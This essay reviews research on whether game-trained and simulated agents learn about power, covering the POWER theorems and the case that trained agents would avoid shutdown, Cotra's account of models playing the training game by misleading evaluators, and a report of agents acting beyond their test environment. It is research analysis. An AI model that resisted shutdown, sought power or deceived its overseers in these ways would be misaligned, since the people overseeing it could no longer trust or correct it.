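Agents may not learn to form alliances even when a game rewards doing so, and Melting Pot's scores measure how much the agents earned, not how they earned it. Designers can also build in a motivation to influence others for its own sake, as Jaques and colleagues did in a 2019 paper that Rachum and colleagues cite. Their agents therefore did not have to discover that influence was useful.

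Earlier methods could get self-interested agents to cooperate by making them account for how their co-players learn, but researchers usually had to specify in advance how that learning worked. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) instead trained agents with memory against a wide variety of co-players. Within a single episode, the agents learned to find a good response to whichever co-player they met, and the researchers see this as a scalable route to cooperation. But finding a good response doesn't require a model of the co-player's beliefs, because good statistics on its moves may be enough.

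### When agents represent their partners

In early work on machine theory of mind, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2018) trained network components specifically to infer the internal states of other agents. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues asked whether ordinary agents would learn to represent their partners without such components in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025).

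Their agents played Overcooked-AI, a game in which two cooks make soup together. Partners differed in how fast they could prepare ingredients and how fast they could serve. The agent couldn't observe these speeds directly, but it had an extra action for telling the partner which of the two jobs to do. It was rewarded for soup and, early in training, for the steps of cooking, but not for modelling its partner.

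With new partners, the agent outperformed both an agent without memory and an agent trained with a single partner. It tended to give each partner the job that partner did faster. When the researchers replaced the partner halfway through an episode with one with the opposite strengths, the agent reassigned the jobs and soup production rose again. Probes could decode the partner's speeds from the agent's memory, and became more accurate as the episode went on.

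The researchers then trained agents that met the same range of partners but could not tell them what to do. These agents' memories contained much less information about partners, even less than the memory of an agent trained with only one partner. An agent apparently learns more about others when it has some power over them, because it can then use what it learns.

This is some of the best evidence that the right environment can lead an agent trained from scratch to represent another agent, but it covers only a small part of what strategic awareness requires. The agents represented how fast a partner worked, not its goals or beliefs. In a related experiment, agents that could not see their partner still adapted to how competent it was. They made 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for agents trained with one partner and 1.08 for agents without memory. They could have adapted just by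 keeping track of results. In the main experiment, the partners also always did the job they were given, so an agent had no reason to learn how to gain or keep authority.

### Do language-model agents model their opponents?

Language-model agents often seem to use what they know about beliefs and intentions. *Readable Minds* (2026) describes poker agents that wrote down models of their opponents in plain language and departed from a standard strategy to exploit particular players. *ToM2Vec* (2026) tested an agent's understanding of false beliefs by having it watch two other players in a version of Overcooked with cupboards. The agent scored 0.88 over 50 runs with the paper's theory-of-mind training, but it had already scored 0.74 without it.

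In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) used programmed opponents whose beliefs and probabilities they could look up, so they could check more precisely what a model knew. Their game is a simple version of hide-and-seek. In each of 50 rounds, both players choose between two options. The seeker gains a point if the choices match and loses one if they don't, and the hider's score is the reverse. Some opponents follow simple rules, such as repeating a choice that won and switching after a loss. Others model how their opponent learns.

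Models could improve their play without making better predictions. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on examples of good moves. Against an opponent that models learning, its average score per match as seeker was −13.5 before this training and 2.3 after it. Its average as hider also improved, from −14.4 to −1.2. A version trained in a similar way also played better, but its predictions on six short recorded matches had an error of 0.131, worse than the 0.052 it would have got by always predicting a 50% chance.

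Another model, trained by reinforcement learning, averaged 38.3 out of a possible 50 points as seeker against the opponent that repeats winning choices. It scored only 1.0 against an opponent that models learning, and −8.6 against the language model GPT-5.4. It had probably learned to exploit a simple pattern, which helped little against opponents without one.

GPT-5.4 had a more specific weakness in inferring its opponent's beliefs. When Xie and colleagues told it what its opponent believed, it picked the best move in 96.3% of 54 decisions, up from 66.7% without that help. When it had to infer the beliefs from the history of play, its error was more than twice that of a constant guess. Asking it to state the beliefs before predicting the next move did not reliably improve the prediction. Xie and colleagues describe a similar gap in SymmToM, a 2022 experiment with reinforcement learners.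 Agents that modelled others' mental states beat agents that didn't, but did worse than agents given the true states.

The poker agents' notes are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. Xie and colleagues caution that a prediction a model writes before acting may not have caused the action. A fluent description of an opponent can also be wrong. If GPT-5.4's weakness carried over to the orchard, a similar agent might deal skilfully with a guard once told what he believed, yet misjudge him when it had to infer his beliefs from his behaviour.

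## Defining power inside an environment

When one orchard agent shuts the gate, it gains power over the other in the everyday sense, but researchers need a definition they can calculate to check whether an agent has learned anything about power. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) starts from the idea that power is the ability to achieve many different goals. Money gives people power because it helps with most goals, while being tied up leaves someone with little power because it makes most goals harder to reach.

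### POWER and how to calculate it

Their measure, POWER, is how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many goals it might have:

$$\text{POWER}_D(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim D}\left[ V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s) \right]$$

Here s is the state and γ is the discount factor. R is a reward function, which represents one possible goal by assigning a reward to every state, and D is the distribution of goals. V* is the total discounted reward that the best policy for that goal would earn from s, and E is the average over goals. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets that reward just for being in s. The fraction in front turns the discounted total into an average per step, since the total would otherwise grow without limit as γ approached 1.

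Suppose an agent stands at a junction with k open rooms. It has to leave the junction, and once it enters a room it stays there for good. Each room's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent knows these numbers when it chooses. It goes to the best room and earns that room's reward, M, at every later step:

$$V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s) = \gamma M + \gamma^2 M + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, M$$

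Multiplying by (1−γ)/γ leaves M, so POWER is the average value of the highest of k random numbers between 0 and 1. These numbers divide the line from 0 to 1 into k+1 gaps of equal average length, so the highest is on average k/(k+1). The agent's POWER is 0.75 with three open rooms and 0.67 with two. With one, the agent has no choice, so its POWER is 0.5, the average reward of a single room.

A state's POWER depends on which goals go into the average. If every goal in D rewarded only being switched off, the switched-off state would have the highest POWER.

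### Power over another agent

If a second player locks two of the three rooms before the agent chooses, without knowing what the agent wants, the agent's POWER falls from 0.75 to 0.5. One agent has power over another to the extent that its choices can change what the other can achieve. By this definition, the second player has power over the agent even if it leaves every room open, because it could have locked two of them.

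A player that can predict what others want gets far more out of its control over the doors. If the second player knows the agent's goal, it can lock the two best rooms and leave the agent with the worst of the three, which averages 0.25. It can also lock the two worst, in which case the agent still averages 0.75 and loses nothing.

How much power an agent can lose also depends on what it knows how to do. Turner and colleagues point out that, on their main definition, anyone choosing a lottery ticket has the power to win, since some choice would win. Their second definition, for agents with limited knowledge, replaces the best possible policy for each goal with the best one the agent knows. A newcomer that can't tell which door leads where averages only 0.5 with all three rooms open, so locking two of them takes no power from it until it has learned the layout. Similarly, locking the ramps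 in hide-and-seek took no power from seekers that hadn't yet learned to climb them. Learning can thus increase how much power an agent can lose, even when the rules of its world stay the same.

### Agents with unrelated goals

Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, extended POWER to two agents in a grid maze with 31 cells. Agent H represents a human and agent A a powerful AI. The researchers trained H on many randomly drawn goals, then froze its policies and trained A against them, also on random goals. A learns second because they expect a powerful AI to learn much faster than people do. H's POWER is then

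$$\text{POWER}_H(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}\left[ V_H(s \mid \pi_H, \pi_A) - R_H(s) \right]$$

where V_H is what H's frozen policy, π_H, earns once A has adapted to it with policy π_A. The average covers both agents' possible goals.

Although the two agents' goals were statistically unrelated, positions that gave one agent high POWER tended to give the other low POWER. The table shows the correlation between the two agents' POWER, which would be −1 if one agent's gain always matched the other's loss and 0 if there were no such relationship.

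| Agents | Can pass through each other | Can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

When the agents couldn't share a cell, short-sighted agents conflicted less, because standing next to each other reduced both agents' options. Far-sighted agents conflicted more, because A could now trap H in a dead-end corridor. A's POWER was highest when H was in the corridor and A was two steps away from being able to block the exit. Harris and simonsdsuo saw this effect appear fairly abruptly as γ rose above about 0.9. In the orchard, too, seizing control was worthwhile only for an agent that discounted lightly.

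So agents with unrelated goals tend to compete over the means of achieving them. In an earlier experiment on a 3 by 3 grid, the same researchers found that the conflict in POWER disappeared only when the correlation between the agents' rewards reached about 0.2.

Some of this conflict comes from how the researchers sampled the goals. Each goal assigned a random reward to every pair of positions, so each agent cared where the other one stood. This is why the agents conflicted even when they could walk through each other. If each agent had only wanted to reach a favourite square, they would have had nothing to compete over. The corridor is better evidence, because there one agent could physically block the other. The correlations also don't show that either agent fought for positions, since they only describe how valuable the positions are to each agent.

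### Empowerment

An older measure, empowerment, leaves goals out entirely. Salge and colleagues defined it in 2014 as the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about what it will observe n steps later:

$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1 \dots a_n)} I(a_1 \dots a_n;\, s_n)$$

I is mutual information, measured in bits, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its next n actions. Empowerment is high when the agent's actions largely determine what happens next, and zero when they make no difference. In a deterministic environment, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about.

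| Open rooms | POWER | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1 bit |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.58 bits |

Researchers can calculate empowerment without deciding which goals to consider, but they must choose the number of steps, n, and in some worlds the result depends on whether n is odd or even. Empowerment can also miss a difference in control. Suppose an agent passes through one of two corridors and then enters one of two rooms. In one building, either corridor leads to both rooms. In another, each corridor leads to a different room. The agent can reach two places at each step in both buildings, so its empowerment is the same. POWER is higher in the first building because the agent can choose its favourite corridor and its favourite room independently.

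Both measures can describe power over others. Turner and colleagues cite game experiments in which an agent designed to minimise a human player's empowerment behaved like an adversary, while agents designed to maximise it were helpful. Because designers chose these objectives, the experiments don't show that an agent would learn on its own that controlling others is useful.

### What the theorems show

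Turner and colleagues prove that in many environments, most goals make it best to keep more options open. For any reward function, "most" is counted over all the ways of rearranging its rewards among the states. Suppose one door leads to room A, another leads to a hall with rooms B and C, and the rewards are 1, 2 and 3. In four of the six possible arrangements, the 3 is in B or C, so the hall is the better choice twice as often as room A. The proof needs this kind of symmetry, in which the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one.

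The result about shutdown follows the same pattern. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, while an agent that stays on can usually settle in many other states. If the agent maximises only its long-run average reward, avoiding shutdown is therefore better for most goals. In Turner and colleagues' Pac-Man example, arbitrary rewards replace the usual scoring, and under most of them it is still better to move away from a nearby ghost, because being caught ends the game.

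These theorems assume a finite number of states, an agent that can see the whole state, and a policy that is exactly optimal. The researchers expect their main conclusions to hold more widely but say they haven't proved that superintelligent agents would seek power. They also don't yet know when policies that seek POWER would disempower other agents, which matters most for power over humans.

The best policy doesn't always go to a high-POWER state, either. Suppose a hub leads to three rooms and a shortcut leads to two of them. The hub has a POWER of 0.75 and the shortcut 0.67. Yet two times out of three, the shortcut leads to the agent's favourite room, and going through the hub would waste time. Turner and colleagues use an example with these same numbers to show that the definition of POWER doesn't guarantee that optimal policies seek it.

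### Do the theorems apply to trained networks?

Critics object that results about optimal policies for random rewards are weak evidence about real networks. Developers choose rewards to get the behaviour they want, and trained policies are rarely optimal. A network also may not pursue its training reward, or any other goal, in the way the theorems assume.

A 2022 sequel by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli drops the requirement that the agent act optimally. The agent's decision procedure only has to be retargetable, meaning that changing which outcomes carry high rewards would redirect its choices. An agent that picks the best room nine times out of ten meets this condition, and for most arrangements of the rewards it will still choose the hall with two rooms more often than the single room.

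Developers choose the rewards, but Krakovna and Kramar (2023) argue in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* that training constrains an agent's goal only in the states the agent visits during training. In the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so a goal of reaching the coin and a goal of reaching the end would have produced the same behaviour. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

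Krakovna and Kramar then consider a new situation in which the agent can either shut down or move on to states it never met in training. Suppose it could keep returning to any of n such states. For every goal that makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of those states gives n other goals that fit the training equally well but make it best to stay on. Avoiding shutdown is therefore best under at least n/(n+1) of the goals compatible with training, or 90% if n is 9.

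This proof assumes that the agent learns a goal, that the goal is drawn at random from all those compatible with training, and that the agent cannot reach any training state from the new situation. It also requires finite sets of states and actions, rewards that are never negative, and light discounting. The random draw is the hardest assumption to accept. The CoinRun agent behaved in new levels much as it had in training, and a network that had always accepted shutdown might also keep accepting it in new situations. Krakovna and Kramar call for work on how likely their assumptions are to hold.

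Turner has become more doubtful about his original paper. A later version, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Turner et al. formal results*, adds a footnote saying that the paper assumes reward functions reasonably describe a trained agent's goals. The assumption is roughly true in some cases, such as chess with a reward only for winning, and false in others. In 2022 Turner argued that an agent need not come to want the reward that shaped it, and he has since said that the original paper wrongly assumes it does. He now considers optimal policies a misleading way to think about making AI safe. He still thinks the theorems are informative about agents that choose plans by their expected results, such as how many diamonds a plan would produce.

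That makes the theorems more relevant to strategic awareness than to reinforcement learners in general, because Carlsmith's definition concerns agents that plan. But even a planner's choices can be hard to predict from power alone. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the claim that agents would seek power, but argues that in many situations no suitable notion of power ranks the available options. For example, one door might lead to a library and a workshop and another to a kitchen and a garden, and which is more useful depends on the goal. According to the paper, predictions should be better when an agent has a chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which would help with almost any goal.

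### Having, reaching and representing power

An agent can reach a powerful position by luck, and it can reach one regularly without understanding why the position is useful. Claims that an agent is in a powerful position, that it regularly reaches such positions, and that it understands their usefulness therefore need different evidence.

| Claim | Example in the orchard | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
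| A state has high POWER | An agent next to the lever could do well at many goals | The world's rules, a set of goals and a discount factor |
| A policy tends to reach such states | Agents trained on different goals keep going to the lever | Behaviour across many goals, compared with a suitable baseline |
| An agent represents power | An agent predicts what its rival could no longer do with the gate shut | Tests with new rules and goals, and study of the agent's network |

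Researchers can calculate the POWER of a state in a small world without training any agent, but behaviour takes more care to interpret. An agent rewarded for berries might go to the lever only because the lever brings berries. If agents rewarded for berries, for exploring and for staying near the rival all went to the lever first, that would be much better evidence of a general tendency to gain power. Researchers would also have to check that the lever wasn't on the way to everything else.

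It is harder to establish that an agent represents power, partly because ordinary training gives it little reason to do so. DreamerV3's critic, for example, estimates future reward for the one goal it was trained on, whereas POWER is an average over many goals. An agent trained on many goals, as in XLand, has more use for something like that average, because if it can recognise a generally useful position, it doesn't have to relearn the position's value for every goal. Turner and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Schaul and colleagues in which a system learned regularities in the value of states across different goals, so an agent could plausibly learn something close to POWER. It might still represent only that the lever is useful, and not what the lever does to its rival.

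To test for that, researchers could try to read from the activity in the agent's network which places its rival can still reach. They could then alter that activity and see whether the agent's plan changed to match. They could also repeat the test in which the rival sometimes has a second way in. This time, the agent would have an unfamiliar key instead of the lever and a new goal, such as keeping the rival away from a well.

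## What an environment must contain for an agent to learn about power over humans

An agent that has never met a lever, a rival or a reason to want control can't pass a test of whether it understands them. To work out what its environment would have to contain, suppose a designer turns the orchard into a small society:

- Twenty agents live there, and they want different things.
- Berries keep, so agents can store them, trade them and pay wages with them.
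- Agents can lock one another out, hire one another, argue and give orders.
- An episode lasts 100,000 steps.
- The map, the agents' goals and the rules of ownership change between episodes.
- A library holds books about real people and their institutions.

Each feature stands for one condition, and removing any one would limit what an agent trained from scratch could learn. Without lasting means, long episodes and variety, the agent would struggle to form any useful concept of power. To learn about power over others, it would also need other agents and ways to affect them, and to learn about power over humans, it would need the library or some substitute.

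### Lasting means, long episodes and variety

Carlsmith's definition concerns both gaining and maintaining power, so the environment must let an agent keep some of what it gains. Suppose berries rot within a step and every gate springs open as soon as an agent lets go of the lever. An agent could still learn to pull the lever at the right moment, but nothing it gained now would help it later, so it would have no power to maintain.

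The means also have to serve several purposes. If a lever only ever leads to berries, the agent learns only that the lever is useful for getting berries. But if reaching the berries sometimes takes a ladder, sometimes a boat and sometimes a bridge, timber is worth storing before the agent knows which it will have to build, even if it only ever wants berries. An agent could learn this much without other agents around, just as POWER applies to a single agent choosing between rooms.

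Control also has to last long enough to repay what it cost. Let r be the reward per step without control, R the reward per step with it, k the number of steps an agent spends gaining control while earning nothing, and T the length of the episode. Without discounting, seizing control pays if

$$(T-k)R > Tr, \quad \text{that is,} \quad T > k\,\frac{R}{R-r}$$

In the original orchard, R is 1/2, r is 1/4 and k is 20, so seizing the gate increases the agent's total income only in episodes longer than 40 steps. If control raised the agent's income per step by only a tenth, the threshold would be 220 steps. If seizing control took 10,000 steps and doubled the agent's income per step, the threshold would be 20,000. Discounting raises all of these thresholds.

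The formula counts decisions, so an environment can meet this condition without running for years. DreamerV3 took 36,000 steps in half an hour of Minecraft, but a story can cover a king's whole reign in a hundred choices. A designer could also start some short episodes with the agent already in charge of the gate. The agent could then learn what control is worth, though it wouldn't practice giving something up to gain control.

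If the map, goals and rules never changed, running to the lever out of habit would work as well as understanding the gate. Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* uses text prediction to explain why variety discourages such habits. A model that only had to predict wedding announcements in the *New York Times* could memorise them, but one that has to predict many kinds of text very accurately can't memorise them all, which pushes it towards principles that hold across them, such as how cause and effect work and how people think.

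The orchard society would have to vary what control depends on, which might be a gate in one episode, the only well in the next, and then the right to decide who speaks at a meeting. An agent that always ran to the lever would fail in most of these episodes, whereas one that looked for whatever the others depended on could do well in all of them. Varying the wrong features would not help. XLand varied its terrain and goals widely, yet its agents could do well without working out what their co-players wanted.

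### Other agents and the ways to affect them

If the designer replaced the other nineteen agents with boulders that roll along fixed paths, an agent could learn to block or avoid them. It couldn't learn to bribe or threaten them, because bribes and threats work only on something with goals of its own. If the other agents all shared its goal, as AdA's partners did, it could learn to divide up the work but would have little reason to compete over who was in charge.

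Jake Cannell (2022), in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, argues that an agent that must cooperate and compete with other intelligent agents will learn models of their goals without special training. The experiments with Overcooked and XLand support the weaker claim that agents learn about others mainly when they can use what they learn.

Suppose the designer keeps the other agents but allows the learning agent only to observe them. If it is trained to predict everything it sees, it might still learn to follow their power struggles. But it would have no way to find out what its own attempts to influence them would achieve.

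Different ways of affecting others require different things of the agents on the receiving end:

| Action | What the other agent must have | Example in the orchard society |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | A body that something can block | Shutting a rival out |
| Pay | A want it can't easily satisfy alone | Offering berries for guarding the gate |
| Persuade | Beliefs that words can change | Telling a rival that the trees are bare |
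| Command | A reason to obey, and the ability to refuse | Ordering a guard to shut the gate |

An agent that can only restrain others has to do all the restraining itself. If it can pay or command others, it can have them do the restraining, and they can direct others in turn. Rulers depend on this kind of delegation because they can't personally guard every gate. An agent whose environment offered only locks and beams could learn about control at close range, but not about the kind of power that matters most among people.

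An agent can't learn what makes others stop obeying it if they have no ability to refuse. This ability is easy to leave out of an environment, and the Overcooked experiment left it out.

### What a simulated society would know about us

Now suppose the designer removes only the library and trains the agents until they are experts in orchard politics. They hire guards, play rivals off against each other and know whom to pay first. What would they know about humans?

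The orchard agents couldn't answer Carlsmith's test questions about extra computing power and resisting shutdown, because they have never encountered a computer or a human.

Some of the agents' general beliefs would also be true of people. For example, they might have learned that someone with one supplier is easier to pressure than someone with several. To use this against a real company, though, they would have to know that the company exists and who supplies it.

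Other beliefs could be badly wrong. In one Melting Pot game, a player that loses an encounter returns after 200 steps, and in XLand a tagged player returns after three seconds. An agent trained in such a world would learn that removing someone only sets them back briefly. It would misjudge what a threat to a person's life means and how other people respond to a killing.

The orchard agents could therefore understand power over one another very well and still lack strategic awareness in Carlsmith's sense. Books could supply the missing information, and video, conversations with people, and rules copied from real institutions could supply some of it. A designer who models a simulated court on a real one passes on some knowledge of real courts, even without intending to.

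Researchers have already built simulated societies, but the language models in them start with human knowledge. In CETaS's *Welcome to Willowbrook*, a study of a simulated town, two agents meet at the library and arrange to have coffee at three o'clock. Software agents have no use for coffee and could have picked up the custom from text about people, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what a society would discover for itself. The Transmitter's *Digital humans in a virtual world* describes a project that placed 1,000 virtual agents in Minecraft and observed the collective behaviour that emerged. That population is large enough for politics, but researchers would need agents with no knowledge of human society to learn whether an institution had been discovered or remembered.

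Human knowledge doesn't make such a society realistic either. In *Is this the real life?*, Zhou, Su and colleagues point out that many simulations use a single language model to write every character's lines, whereas real people keep things from one another. A blackmailer's power, for instance, depends on who knows a secret, so an agent would learn about it poorly from characters that all share the same information.

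### Seven environments compared

| Environment | Others with their own goals | Means that serve many goals and last | Ways to affect others | Time for control to pay | Variety in what control depends on | Information about humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-seek | A rival team | Locks last, but serve one goal | Restrain | 240 steps, enough for building forts | Little | None |
| XLand (2021) | Yes, with hidden goals | Objects serve many goals, but control is brief | Restrain for a few seconds | 900 steps | Many goals, few kinds of control | None |
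| Minecraft (DreamerV3) | Creatures only | Tools and materials | Fight or block creatures | 36,000 steps, but distant rewards count for little | Varied land, no society | None |
| Melting Pot | Yes | Some, such as a guarded room | Restrain and punish | Up to the game; 1,000 steps in one | Varied games and unfamiliar players | None |
| Generated worlds with people (Genie 4) | People who act as if they have goals | Little that lasts reliably | Talk, with uncertain effects | A few minutes | Potentially wide | How people look, move and speak |
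| Text games (MACHIAVELLI) | Characters in a story | Money and status | Many ways, chosen from a menu | Yes, since stories can skip time | Wide across games, little within one | Fiction written by people |
| Real computer work | Real people | Money, accounts and access rights | Pay, persuade and sometimes command | Depends on the task, though effects can outlast it | Wide | Extensive |

The four environments without information about humans come closest to testing whether an agent can discover power for itself, but they give it mostly physical ways to affect others. Payment, persuasion and command become common only in environments that people have filled with their own writing, images or messages, where it is harder to tell what the agent has discovered for itself.

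Computer work meets more of the conditions than any of the games. Cotra describes a version in which a model sees an ordinary screen, presses keys, emails colleagues, joins calls and writes software. A password or a budget is useful for many purposes and can outlast the task in which the agent got it. But an agent has little reason to acquire either if its task ends within the hour and rewards only a finished spreadsheet.

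An environment can also contain things its designers did not list. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents tested in 2026 acted on real systems beyond their test environment.

### MACHIAVELLI and power in text games

MACHIAVELLI, which Alexander Pan and colleagues released in 2023, was an early attempt to measure power-seeking in a setting that includes money, status and deceit. It contains 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenes (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, 2025). The agent reads a scene and picks an action from a menu. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that the games are deterministic, so the same choice in the same scene always has the same result.

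Labels on the scenes record harm to other characters, ethical violations such as stealing and deception, and four kinds of power. These are physical energy, money, influence on others' well-being, and social influence. An agent's power score is

$$\text{Power}(\pi) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(E_{energy} + E_{money} + E_{wellbeing} + E_{influence}\right)$$

where k is the number of playthroughs and each E adds up one kind of power over all the scenes in playthrough i. Unlike POWER, this score adds up what happened along the way, not what the agent could have achieved.

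Mujtaba and colleagues re-ran ten of the games. They trained a separate agent on each one for 50,000 steps, using a pretrained language model to process the text. They also trained a version with an "artificial conscience", a classifier that lowers the estimated value of actions it classifies as immoral, harmful or power-seeking. They also had Llama 2 7B, a small language model from 2023, play the games without training on them.

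| Agent | Points, as a percentage of the maximum | Power score (random play = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 |
| Trained for reward | 29.7 | 164 |
| Trained for reward with the artificial conscience | 27.7 | 106 |
| Llama 2 7B | 12.8 | 101 |

Training for reward raised the power score by 64%, but this may not show that agents learn to use power to get what they want. The artificial conscience removed about nine-tenths of that increase, and the agent lost only 7% of its points. If power had been the main route to reward, the agent should have lost much more. In these ten games, an agent could apparently earn nearly as much by other routes, so it had only a weak reason to learn how power is useful.

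The trained agents could also have done well without understanding power. Each one played a single deterministic game many times, so it could learn which choices worked in that game, much as an orchard agent learns to run to the lever. Llama 2 barely beat random play at earning points, so its low power score isn't evidence that it was ignorant of power or held back from seeking it.

The menus also limit what an agent can learn about getting its way. Mujtaba and colleagues developed a method that steers a trained agent by adjusting the probabilities of its choices. They found that killing and physical harm tended to rise and fall with power-seeking, while deception and spying tended to move in the opposite direction. They suggest that the stories often offer a milder wrong, such as deceiving someone, as the alternative to killing them. An agent could learn this trade-off from how the menus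 were written, and it might not hold elsewhere.

Researchers still use MACHIAVELLI, now as one test among many. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 tests, including MACHIAVELLI, than a comparison model trained from the same starting point with the same amount of computation. The difference is therefore more likely to reflect the models' behaviour than their knowledge about power, which makes the benchmark a poor measure of strategic awareness.

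### Training that rewards understanding the trainers

In most of the games above, a program awards the points, and the agent can't influence it by understanding people. Cotra considers training in which people judge much of the work. She imagines a company that first trains a model to predict text and video and to imitate people at computers, then applies reinforcement learning on tasks that range from games and software to business advice. She assumes that this training makes the model capable of automating scientific research. To simplify the argument, she also assumes that the company races ahead and that it takes only the obvious safety precautions, but she doesn't claim that either is true.

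Evaluators make mistakes, and a model can learn to predict some of them. A model that goes along with an evaluator's false belief will score higher than one that contradicts it. In Cotra's example, a model trained by the Catholic Church in the 1400s would earn more reward by hiding a discovery that the Earth goes round the Sun. Training therefore strengthens behaviour that uses knowledge of what evaluators believe, value and overlook. Cotra calls this strategy "playing the training game".

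If she is right, human evaluation gives a model both facts about people and a reason to use them, because the evaluators decide the reward. The orchard library also provides facts about people, but an agent that earns points only for berries may have no use for them. A model that learns to sway its evaluators has learned something about influencing real people, although much less than it would need to run a company or a country.

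Cotra expects such a model to learn a great deal about its own position too. She imagines a scale of situational awareness that starts with computer-controlled video game characters and moves up to laboratory mice, then to dogs that know they are less likely to get into trouble if they steal food when nobody is looking, and then to schoolchildren. She compares the model to an associate at a law firm who knows that drinking with colleagues after work affects the chances of making partner. The model would have plenty of evidence about its position, because its tasks would involve working with people, its evaluators would probably tell it that it was a machine learning model, and it would have to understand how developers train such models in order to do AI research itself.

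This is an argument, not an experimental result, and it depends on a far more capable model than those in the game experiments. Cotra isn't convinced by people who expect training to favour honesty because it is a simpler strategy. In her scenario, honesty can at best match the reward from playing the training game, and it usually earns less.

Jagadeesh and colleagues provide some evidence for the more hopeful view. In one experiment, they rewarded good behaviour only in conversations about health, and the model also became less deceptive in other areas and cheated less on impossible coding tasks. But this result doesn't settle the dispute, because Cotra also expects ordinary safety training to make a model behave well on the tests its developers can devise, and she thinks a model playing the training game would pass them.

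### Keeping simulated agents ignorant

Cotra thinks that even if a company censored the most obvious clues about humans from training, a model as capable as the one she imagines would find others. Removing every clue would eliminate much of the model's commercial value, because it could hardly automate research while knowing nothing about computers or people.

Cannell accepts that loss because his agents are test subjects rather than products. He proposes to raise them in "simboxes", simulated worlds sealed off from outside knowledge. Human judges would watch how the agents treat one another, and the agents would never learn that anyone was watching. The aim is to find designs for minds that become altruistic as they grow more capable. Developers could then use those designs in the real world.

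Cannell thinks the agents would remain ignorant mainly because they would lack the concepts to suspect anything. They would live in worlds without advanced technology, perhaps with magic in its place, and would have no words for computation or simulation. Greater intelligence wouldn't make up for this, in his view, because what an agent can do depends on what it has had the chance to learn. In his example, a genius such as Einstein growing up in a village around 400 BCE might at best become a philosopher like Plato, and would more likely become a farmer.

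Cannell and Cotra therefore agree that an agent without human knowledge would be far less capable in our world. But Cannell wants developers to test less knowledgeable agents first, while Cotra asks what would happen if a company trained the most useful model it could.

One difficulty with Cannell's plan, which he raises himself, is that agents might come to believe in a god who judges them after death, as people in many societies have. They would then have a selfish reason to behave well, and the judges could no longer tell whether they were altruistic. He considers this a bigger problem than agents discovering the simulation and hacking their way out, and he suggests designing worlds where such religions are unlikely to arise.

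Memory is another constraint. Cannell estimates that a cluster of 1,000 graphics processors could run 100 to 1,000 agents in real time or faster, but only if the agents shared most of their skills, concepts and memories. Such near-copies would get little practice in dealing with minds unlike their own. He suggests spreading them across many separate worlds, which would leave fewer agents in each.

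Keeping human knowledge out of a simbox may also be harder than keeping out knowledge of the simulation. The simplest simbox Cannell describes is a text game run by a language model. Even if the model never mentioned computers, its villages would probably have landlords, priests and soldiers who behaved like the ones in human writing. The agents could then learn a good deal about how power works among people without suspecting that people exist.

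A simbox would also give agents plenty of practice with power. In Cannell's most demanding test, agents cooperate and compete until one gains control of its world. The winner can keep that power forever if all the other agents die, or give up its own life to bring them back and empower them. An agent that reached this point would have met nearly every condition except detailed knowledge of real humans. Cannell would let little more than a score out of most simulations and would transfer an agent's full knowledge only if the expected benefit justified the risk. If developers let such an agent learn about the real world, ignorance would no longer limit how it could use its understanding of power, and they would be relying on the altruism they had tested.

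## Whether strategic skill learned in games carries over to the real world

A game can teach several things, and perhaps only some of them carry over to the real world. An agent that had mastered the politics of the orchard society, for example, might still be helpless in a real company.

| What might transfer | Example in the orchard | Test outside the orchard |
|---|---|---|
| Perception and movement | Recognising a lever and pulling it | Can it work a real lever with a robot arm? |
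| Reasoning habits | Comparing what would follow from each move | Does it solve maths problems by checking every case? |
| Knowledge of how others behave | Expecting a hungry guard to take a bribe | Can it predict what a real guard will do? |
| Dispositions | Looking for flaws in how points are awarded | Does it cheat on an office task? |

Passing one of these tests is weak evidence that a model would pass the others. A model that gets better at maths after playing poker, for example, may still be no better at predicting people. The transfer tests in hide-and-seek, XLand and SIMA 2 all took place inside games, and they mostly measured how well agents found their way around and handled objects.

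### From simulated friction to real people

Simulation has worked well for teaching robots physical skills. No simulator matches a real machine exactly, since the real lever may be stiffer or the camera slightly tilted. Engineers therefore vary such features at random during training and try to raise the average score over the whole range:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\left[U_\xi(\pi)\right]$$

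Here ξ is one combination of settings such as stiffness and camera angle, p is the distribution the engineers draw it from, and U is the total reward that policy π earns under that combination. A policy that can pull both stiff and loose levers will probably manage the real one, even if nobody has measured its stiffness, as long as that stiffness falls within the range p covers.

A designer could treat a guard in the same way and vary the bribe he accepts between two and ten berries. But a real guard might refuse any bribe, report it, or take it and leave the gate shut. The designer has to think of these responses to include them, and far more facts matter about a person than about a lever.

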